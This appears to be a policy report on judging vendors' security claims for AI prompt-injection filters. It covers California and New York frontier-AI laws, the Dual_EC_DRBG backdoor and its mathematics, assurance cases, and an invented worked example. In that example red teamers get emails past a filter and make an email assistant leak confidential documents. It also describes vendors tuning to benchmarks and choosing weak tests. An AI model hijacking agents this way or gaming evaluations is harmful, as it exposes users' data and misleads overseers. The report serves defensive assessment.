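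### Laws against false statements about AI risk

The title page of California's complaint cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, but not SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models), which has banned some misleading statements since 1 January 2026. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks.

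The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. An honest developer that relied on a weak test might therefore escape liability, especially if other developers used similar tests. Legislators amended the bill to add this exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* limits it to large developers.

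SB 53 covers few ordinary security claims. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An inflated detection rate for a customer service filter would instead fall under the FTC's authority or general consumer law.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53, alleging that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law basically asks a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to enforcing state law. California appears not to have announced any penalty under SB 53 since then.

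New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has yet faced a penalty under it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it closely follows California's law in many respects, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Unlike California's law, it lets the state's financial regulator write and enforce rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The regulator could usefully specify what evidence must support a statement. The law caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

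Before the March amendment, the National Law Review described a ban on knowingly making false or materially misleading statements in documents that the act requires. Enforcers would find it much harder to prove knowledge than to apply the reasonable-basis rule, and the ban would not cover product advertisements. The amendment may have changed this clause, so developers should check the final text.

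### How a suspected backdoor entered a NIST standard

The companies in the cases above allegedly misled customers or the public, but standards bodies can also be misled. The best-known example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST approved in 2006. Encryption depends on unpredictable numbers, so anyone who can predict a generator's output can often work out the keys made from it.

Dual_EC_DRBG uses two fixed points, $P$ and $Q$, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a large number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the number from the result. The generator keeps a secret number $s$, outputs most of the x-coordinate of $sQ$, and then uses the x-coordinate of $sP$ as its next secret number.

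Suppose the person who chose the points knows a number $d$ such that $P = dQ$. From the output, that person can reconstruct $sQ$ and multiply it by $d$:

$$d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP$$

The x-coordinate of $sP$ is the next secret number, so the person can predict everything the generator will produce. The generator hides only 16 bits of each coordinate, which leaves at most 65,536 possibilities to try. About 32 bytes of output is enough to identify the right one. Other people can't do this, because they would have to find $d$ from $P$ and $Q$.

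The NSA, which both protects US government communications and spies on foreign ones, supplied the design and the points. In 2004 John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked where $Q$ came from. An outside consultant on the project replied that $Q$ was essentially the public key for some random private key. The consultant added that the NSA had rejected another way of generating $Q$ and didn't allow public discussion of the idea. The exchange became public a decade later.

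In early 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen showed that the generator's output was slightly biased, and Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko soon confirmed this with an experiment. NIST still included the generator in Special Publication 800-90 that June, alongside three much faster ones.

In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed how the elliptic curve points in NIST's random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG could hide a backdoor. They were careful not to accuse NIST of planting one. That November, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier advised people not to use the generator under any circumstances, but NIST kept it for six more years.

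An appendix let users generate their own points, which would have removed the danger. But Steve Marquess, who managed the validation of the OpenSSL encryption library, later said that a product had to use the published points to pass NIST's validation programme. OpenSSL's version of the generator had passed the required tests in several laboratories, even though a bug that nobody noticed until December 2013 stopped it from working at all.

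An optional method can still become widely used. The security company RSA made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products, and Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that required it to do so. RSA denied ever agreeing to weaken its products.

In September 2013, *The New York Times*, working with *The Guardian* and ProPublica, reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The newspaper wrote that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG. According to one memo it quoted, the NSA had become the "sole editor" of the standard. Within days, NIST advised against using the generator. It removed the generator from its draft guidance in April 2014 and published the final revision in June 2015.

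Nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency kept $d$, and the NSA has never confirmed it. But the agency supplied the points, opposed a safer way of choosing them and kept supporting the generator after the 2007 warning, so a deliberate backdoor is the most likely explanation. Michael Wertheimer, a former NSA research director, wrote in 2015 that the failure to drop that support was "regrettable", but he did not admit to a backdoor.

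Such a backdoor can also help other attackers. In 2015 the network equipment company Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers worked out that someone had replaced the $Q$ in Juniper's version of the generator, which would let that person decrypt customers' traffic.

### What NIST changed

NIST asked a panel of outside experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, to review its work. Their July 2014 report recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers and be able to reject the NSA's advice when necessary. One panel member, Steve Lipner, said NIST's team had trusted the NSA's expertise, relied on a closed community and kept informal records. The team had discussed the problems with the generator at the time but responded too weakly.

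NIST published its reformed procedure as NISTIR 7977 in March 2016, after two rounds of public comment. The document sets out nine principles for cryptographic standards, including transparency, openness, balance, integrity and technical merit. It describes how NIST works with the NSA, which the law still requires NIST to consult. The reforms make the NSA's influence easier for outsiders to see and challenge, but don't remove it.

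### Which lessons apply to AI guidance

Some of the principles in NISTIR 7977, which covers only cryptography, would be just as useful for NIST's guidance on attacks against AI. If NIST published each comment on the AI guidance with its response, outsiders could check whether a warning had gone unanswered, as Kelsey's question about $Q$ effectively did.

Drafters should also have to explain choices that look arbitrary. In an AI standard, these are more likely to be the number of attempts an attacker gets or the prompts in a test than a point on a curve. Calling a weak option "optional" isn't enough, because a contract or validation programme can still require it.

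The likely motive is different, though. Only someone who knew $d$ could exploit the published points, so the NSA could weaken the generator and still expect it to resist other countries. A weak test for prompt injection helps every attacker, so it is far less attractive to a spy agency. A vendor that wants its product to pass has a more obvious reason to support a weak test.

AI guidance also lacks agreed definitions of a break like those in cryptography. A random number generator is considered broken if someone can in practice distinguish its output from true randomness, even slightly. The bias Gjøsteen identified was therefore a recognised flaw before anyone showed how to steal a key. The tolerable rate of hijacking for an AI agent depends on how the agent is used, so a critic of an AI standard may have to argue about how much risk to accept as well as about the evidence.

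Clear definitions also let NIST choose encryption methods through open competitions. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, a candidate for protecting data against quantum computers, in about an hour on a single processor core, and NIST dropped it before it became a standard. A public contest to attack AI defences can also expose weak ones, but surviving it is much weaker evidence of security than surviving an encryption competition, because cryptographers can often relate a method's security to a mathematical problem that people have studied for years.

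Finally, NIST could tell users of Dual_EC_DRBG to switch to one of the three other generators, but if it withdrew its advice on a defence against prompt injection, it might have no reliable replacement to offer except limiting what the agent can do.

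## Deciding whether to accept a claim

Suppose a vendor says that its filter stops 99% of prompt injections against an email assistant. As evidence, the vendor sends a benchmark score, a management certificate and a letter saying that no customer has reported a successful attack. The benchmark covers old attacks, the certificate covers the company's procedures, and the letter covers only what customers noticed, so an assessor can't average them.

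### Assurance cases and the search for defeaters

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence and states the assumptions the argument depends on. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have used such arguments for decades, and call them safety cases when the claim is about safety. The British Ministry of Defence's definition, quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), requires a safety case to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". A safety case for an assistant that only summarises email therefore doesn't cover an assistant that can also send email.

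The writer of the case divides the main claim into smaller claims that someone can check. To protect a company's email, the filter has to catch known attacks and most new ones designed to beat it, while raising few enough false alarms that staff leave it switched on. Something also has to limit the damage when an attack gets through, and all of this has to stay true after the next update. A perfect score on known attacks can't make up for failure against new ones, though a strict limit on the damage might. The management certificate gives a little support to the claim about updates and almost none to the others.

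A defeater is a reason why a claim might not hold. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as an attack email that gets past the filter, and the vendor has to change the claim in response. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, such as the discovery that the vendor trained the filter on the test emails. In that case the filter may still be good, but the vendor needs new evidence.

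*Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends documenting the search for defeaters as part of the case. It also describes a countercase, an argument that the main claim is false. This helps because people who build a case usually want it to succeed. *CoDefeater* (2024) gives the example of a British Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people preparing its safety case had largely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. A vendor who relies on the lack of customer complaints makes a similar mistake.

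AI developers have the same bias when they write their own cases. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that a developer trying to show that a model can't hack may pick tasks that are less likely to bring out the ability. A filter vendor can similarly favor its own product by testing only old attacks. Outside reviewers help, but *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) notes that their expertise varies and that an unstructured search for flaws can become superficial.

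### Methods an assessor can borrow

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers. Developers first state what their safeguards must achieve, against whom and under which assumptions. They then describe the safeguards, document the evidence, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. AISI wants third parties to gather or check some of the evidence. The principles are about stopping users from misusing a model, but the steps also work for an email assistant, where the user is the victim.

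*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could follow these steps. The developer records how many harmful requests each red team member gets the model to fulfil over time, rather than reporting a single success rate. When the system would normally ban a tester's account, it instead notifies the tester and adds a time penalty, so that the test can continue. The developer estimates this penalty from a separate test of how hard it is to get a new account. A risk model then compares the total effort with how long a real attacker would persist.

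Before the test, the developer sets a limit on expected harm, and it doesn't release the model if the estimate exceeds that limit. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that such limits let developers base release decisions on test results. After release, the red team keeps searching, and the developer has to respond before the estimated risk passes the limit. The example allows a month for this, a period Clymer and colleagues call arbitrary.

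The example's weak point is its estimate of how long attackers will persist, which depends partly on expert judgement. The example also considers only novices with less than $30,000. An assessor of an email filter can measure effort in the same way, but can't make the same assumption about attackers, because organised criminals also send malicious email.

For the benchmark score, the assessor can use NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced the draft NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the draft says evaluators should document whether a benchmark directly measures what they care about or is only a proxy, state the uncertainty and avoid overgeneralising. For example, testing a filter on stored attack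 emails is a proxy for testing it against a person who is trying to get past it.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that accuracy alone hides important differences. Its researchers tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. Two agents could have the same accuracy even though one always failed the same tasks and the other failed unpredictably. Failures also varied in severity, from a badly formatted answer to a deleted database. For the email assistant, an attack that leaks a contract should count more than one that spoils a summary.

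In August 2026 NIST published another draft, AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, which describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. This flexibility is useful for a hospital whose needs differ from a bank's. But if every buyer designs its own assessment, the results will be hard to compare, and a vendor that designs its own can leave out the difficult parts.

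### The 99% filter, worked through

All the numbers in this example are invented for illustration.

The assessor first asks the vendor what "99%" and "stops" mean. The vendor explains that version 3.1 of the filter, at its default setting, flagged 990 of 1,000 stored attack emails. The vendor had made these emails by rewording 50 older attacks, so they are much weaker evidence than 1,000 independent ones. Nobody had connected the filter to an email assistant, so "stops" means only that the filter flagged the email.

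The assessor and the buyer then agree on a threat model. The attacker is a criminal who can email any employee, knows how the filter works, and has bought a subscription to it to practise on. The criminal wants the assistant to send a confidential document to an outside address and will spend up to eight hours on each attempt. The threat model excludes dishonest employees and anyone who has already taken over an employee's account. Before seeing any results, the buyer also decides to accept the system if documents leak in no more than 10% of test tasks.

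Next, the assessor asks the vendor for:

- the false alarm rate at the same setting as the 99%
- any earlier attempts to break the filter, including who made them and how long they spent
- unresolved vulnerability reports
- a list of changes since the benchmark test

The vendor has never commissioned an adaptive test. Its brochure advertises a false alarm rate of 0.05%, but that rate comes from a stricter setting for flagging email, and at that setting the filter caught only 93% of the stored attacks.

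The assessor hires four people who have broken similar filters before. Each person gets ten tasks, has eight hours per task, and can see the filter's scores. They get an email past the filter in 22 of the 40 tasks, and in 14 of those the assistant sends the document. Five of the 14 leaks come within the first hour. At $50 an hour, the full eight hours would cost a criminal $400, which could easily be less than a confidential bid is worth.

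The buyer can measure false alarms without specialists. It runs the filter on 20,000 of its own harmless emails, and the filter flags 60, or 0.3%. The buyer receives 50,000 emails a day, so it should expect about 150 false alarms a day. At two minutes each, checking them would take staff five hours.

Documents leaked in 35% of tasks, above the limit of 10%. A better filter might help, but the buyer can reduce the damage faster by changing what the assistant is allowed to do. The buyer adds a rule, enforced by ordinary software, that an employee must approve any email to an outside address after seeing the recipient and attachments. The testers then get the same amount of time to attack the new setup, with volunteers playing the employees. They succeed in 2 of 40 tasks, both times because a hurried volunteer approved a plausible draft.

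The measured rate of 5% is within the buyer's limit. But with only 40 tasks, the true rate for tasks like these could be as high as about 15%, so a cautious buyer would run more tests before giving the assistant access to its most sensitive mailboxes.

| Smaller claim | Remaining doubt | Decision in this illustrative case |
|---|---|---|
| The filter catches known attacks | All the test emails came from 50 older attacks | Accept for those attacks only |
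| It catches attacks designed to beat it | None that matters, since the testers beat it repeatedly | Reject |
| Staff will leave it switched on | Email may look different at busy times of year | Accept if the buyer pays for the checking |
| A successful attack does little damage | Employees may approve drafts carelessly after a few months | Accept with the approval rule, except for sensitive mailboxes |
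| The results will last | The assistant's developer may replace the underlying model | Accept for six months or until something important changes |

The assessor can now write the statement that the evidence supports:

> Version 3.1 of the filter, at its default setting, flagged 990 of 1,000 stored attack emails and 0.3% of one company's harmless email. Skilled testers who knew its design and had eight hours per task got an email past it in 22 of 40 tasks, and made the assistant leak a document in 14 of them. When employees had to approve email to outside addresses, the testers succeeded in 2 of 40 tasks. These results apply only to the tested versions of the filter and the assistant.

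A vendor won't want to print all of this on a product page, but it can't fairly keep the original claim. It could fairly write instead that the filter "caught 99% of known attack emails in our test, but skilled attackers can get past it". The buyer can still use the product, because the approval rule limits what an attacker gains by beating the filter.

### Method or outcome, and who has to prove it

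A regulator that handles hundreds of security claims needs general rules. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) distinguishes prescriptive rules, which tell a company what to do, from performance-based rules, which require a result and leave the method to the company.

A rule that prescribes a test method is easy to enforce, because an inspector can check whether the test took place. But a vendor could run the test, get a bad result and sell the product anyway. A rule about outcomes, such as a limit of 5% on leaks, would let the vendor choose whether to meet it with a better filter or a less powerful assistant. But someone has to measure the outcome, and a vendor could meet the limit by hiring weak attackers to test the product. An outcome rule for security therefore needs to include a minimum test that specifies the attackers' time, access and skill.

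The regulator also has to decide who bears the burden of proof. The vendor has the product, the records and the engineers, so it can usually produce evidence more easily than the regulator can. American advertising law already requires companies to have a reasonable basis for a claim before they make it. The EU's presumption of conformity instead puts the burden on the authority once a provider has followed a cited standard.

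The main objection to placing the burden on vendors is that it favours large firms. One round of the adaptive test above takes 320 hours and, at an illustrative $150 an hour, costs $48,000. That is about 0.05% of revenue for a vendor with $100 million in sales and almost 5% for one with $1 million. The small vendor may leave the market even if its filter is better.

A regulator can reduce this problem by requiring only the evidence each claim needs. A small vendor could advertise its result on stored emails as long as it disclosed that nobody had run an adaptive test. It would have to pay for an adaptive test only if it claimed protection against determined attackers. Small vendors would still be at a disadvantage, because many buyers will prefer an adaptively tested product. Public funding for testing small vendors' products would help more.

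### Pass marks, disclosure and expiry

A pass mark suits buyers who can't interpret a test report. Its weakness is that it is subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being useful once people treat it as a target. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, NIST discusses this in the August draft and warns that a system tuned to a benchmark may not perform as well in the real world. A pass mark also gives a vendor just below it no reason to improve.

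Disclosure lets buyers apply their own limits. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of risk, along with the rate of false alarms on harmless prompts. A similar format for email filters would have exposed the mismatch between the vendor's 99% and its 0.05%. But shared benchmarks give developers a target to tune for. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage et al. argue that transparency isn't enough for the most advanced systems, because many relevant details are confidential and take expertise to interpret.

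A regulator could reasonably require disclosure for all products and set pass marks only for those that can seriously harm people who didn't choose them. A patient, for example, can't choose the filter that protects a hospital's records.

Approvals also need to expire. Brundage proposes that audit findings list the conditions under which they are valid and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing matters such as governance, review major changes when they happen, and use automated monitoring for fast-changing parts of the system.

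Running a full adaptive test after every monthly update to the email assistant would cost an illustrative $576,000 a year. A cheaper scheme would rerun previously successful attacks after each update, which might take an hour, and require a new adaptive test only once a year and whenever the assistant gets a new model or a new power. Rerunning old attacks only checks whether known holes are still closed, so a new weakness could go unnoticed until the next full test.

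Automatic expiry could also discourage vendors from fixing flaws, as has happened with validated encryption products. The rule should let a vendor release a security fix immediately and test it afterwards.

New attacks are harder to write into a rule than new versions, because someone has to decide which attacks matter. One workable trigger would be an attack that the regulator or an independent tester has carried out successfully against the approved product. Another would be a public attack on a very similar product, unless the vendor can show within a month that its own product resists the attack. Regulators can't yet rely on routine monitoring to find such attacks. NIST (2026) drew on three workshops in 2025 to review how organisations monitor AI after release, and found repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring.

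### Verifiable claims, public tests and regulatory markets

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) calls on developers to make claims that evidence could disprove, such as "Our filter caught 990 of these 1,000 emails." Its ten recommendations are meant to help outsiders check claims. Developers would share incidents, run red team exercises and pay people who find flaws. Standards bodies would develop requirements for audit trails, which record how a company built and used a system. Governments would fund computing power so that academics could test companies' claims.

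Companies choose which claims to make. If precise claims expose a company to criticism and vague ones don't, its lawyers will recommend vague ones. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that verification isn't sufficient, that some important claims can't be verified, and that governments and standards bodies have to align companies' incentives with the public interest. A government buyer could help by giving no credit for unverifiable claims when it compares bids.

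Musser and colleagues recommend that governments move beyond writing standards and provide test beds or support audits. They argue that machine learning is too varied for a general standard to specify how a developer should verify a particular model. Their example of a better approach is NIST's Face Recognition Vendor Test, a voluntary programme that lets developers look for biases in their models. For security, they suggest choosing a few high-risk uses and building tools that vendors can use to probe their own models. Policymakers could then track over time how vulnerable products are to known attacks.

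Vendors can tune their products to a published tool, as they can to a benchmark. Hidden test data, like those in NIST's new evaluation programme, reduce this problem, but a hidden collection of emails is still a fixed test. A public test bed for filters would need human or automated attackers who adapt to each product, and its operator would have to pay for them every year. A good test bed could still be cheaper overall than having each buyer hire its own team.

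Clark and Hadfield propose a larger change, in which a government would set the required outcomes and license several private regulators. Each AI company would have to choose one and pay for its services. The private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, while the government would audit their results and could revoke their licences. Both authors had ties to OpenAI at the time. They distinguish their proposal from self-regulation because the private regulators would have to be independent of the companies.

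Clark and Hadfield's detailed example is about evasion attacks on commercial drones. A private regulator might keep a secret set of altered images, test each manufacturer's model on them and require changes before the drones could fly. The government could judge the regulator by how often attacks succeed on drones in use, and could run its own attacks on some of them. Clark and Hadfield hope that a market of private regulators would attract engineers whom a government agency couldn't afford.

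Private regulators may compete by being lenient. Clark and Hadfield themselves discuss the credit rating agencies, which are paid by the bond issuers and gave high ratings to many of the securities that collapsed in 2008. After errors damaged its reputation, Standard & Poor's issued more optimistic ratings than its competitors. They also describe how American aviation officials delegated safety checks to Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. In the 2014 fiscal year, one inspector oversaw almost 400 people doing such delegated work at manufacturers but reviewed the work of only nine.

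The problem is worse for security, because counting successful attacks makes private regulators look better when their customers have poor monitoring and miss attacks. The government would have to run its own adaptive tests, which requires the expertise it was hoping to get from private regulators. It would need less of that expertise, though, because it would oversee perhaps five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies.

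Clark and Hadfield's most encouraging example is the Medical Device Single Audit Program. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept one private auditor's report on a manufacturer's quality management, and officials sit in on some audits to check the auditors. Participation rose from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. The increase shows that manufacturers like the arrangement, but not that their devices became safer, and Clark and Hadfield say it was too early to judge.

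The newest large proposal, Brundage's *Frontier AI Auditing*, also relies on private auditors but adds a body to supervise them, similar to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies. The body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and government would approve its standards. Governments could create demand for audits by requiring them in public contracts, and insurers could by asking for them before covering AI risks.

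This kind of audit system could become an expensive formality, a risk acknowledged in the proposal. An oversight board can easily check whether an auditor filed the right documents, but it's harder to tell whether the auditor's attackers were skilled. The board could occasionally test the attackers on a system with known weaknesses.

### What a small agency can do

A consumer protection agency with 30 employees, none of whom can attack a language model, can still reject many bad claims. Its staff don't need technical training to notice that an advertisement doesn't name the attacker, the number of attempts or the false alarm rate. The agency can send every vendor the same short form asking for these facts, and treat an unanswered question as missing evidence. *CoDefeater* investigates using language models to suggest further reasons for doubt. The agency could use one this way too, but a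 member of staff should decide which reasons matter.

The agency can use NIST AI 800-2 to check a benchmark report. NIST says automated benchmarks can be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. A best-practice document by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, may also help. But it doesn't cover red-team testing or the interpretation of results, so the agency can't use it to judge whether an adaptive test was good enough.

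If the agency is buying the email assistant for itself, its ordinary IT staff can measure false alarms on its own email. They can also list everything the assistant is allowed to do and switch off what nobody needs. An assistant that can't send email can't email a document to a criminal, however weak the filter is. (It might still leak data in other ways, for example by loading an image from an attacker's website, so the list has to include web access.)

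The agency needs outside help for the adaptive test. If ten agencies split the illustrative $48,000 cost, each would pay $4,800. They could all accept the same report, as the medical device regulators do. They could then spend the savings on a second team to repeat a sample of the work, since a single careless tester could otherwise mislead all ten.

If the agency can't get an adaptive test, it can say so in its decision. It might approve the assistant for six months, for routine mail only, and mark the filter's resistance to skilled attackers as unknown. It should avoid publishing a list of "approved" filters based on a public benchmark, because buyers would take the agency's name as evidence of security that nobody had tested.
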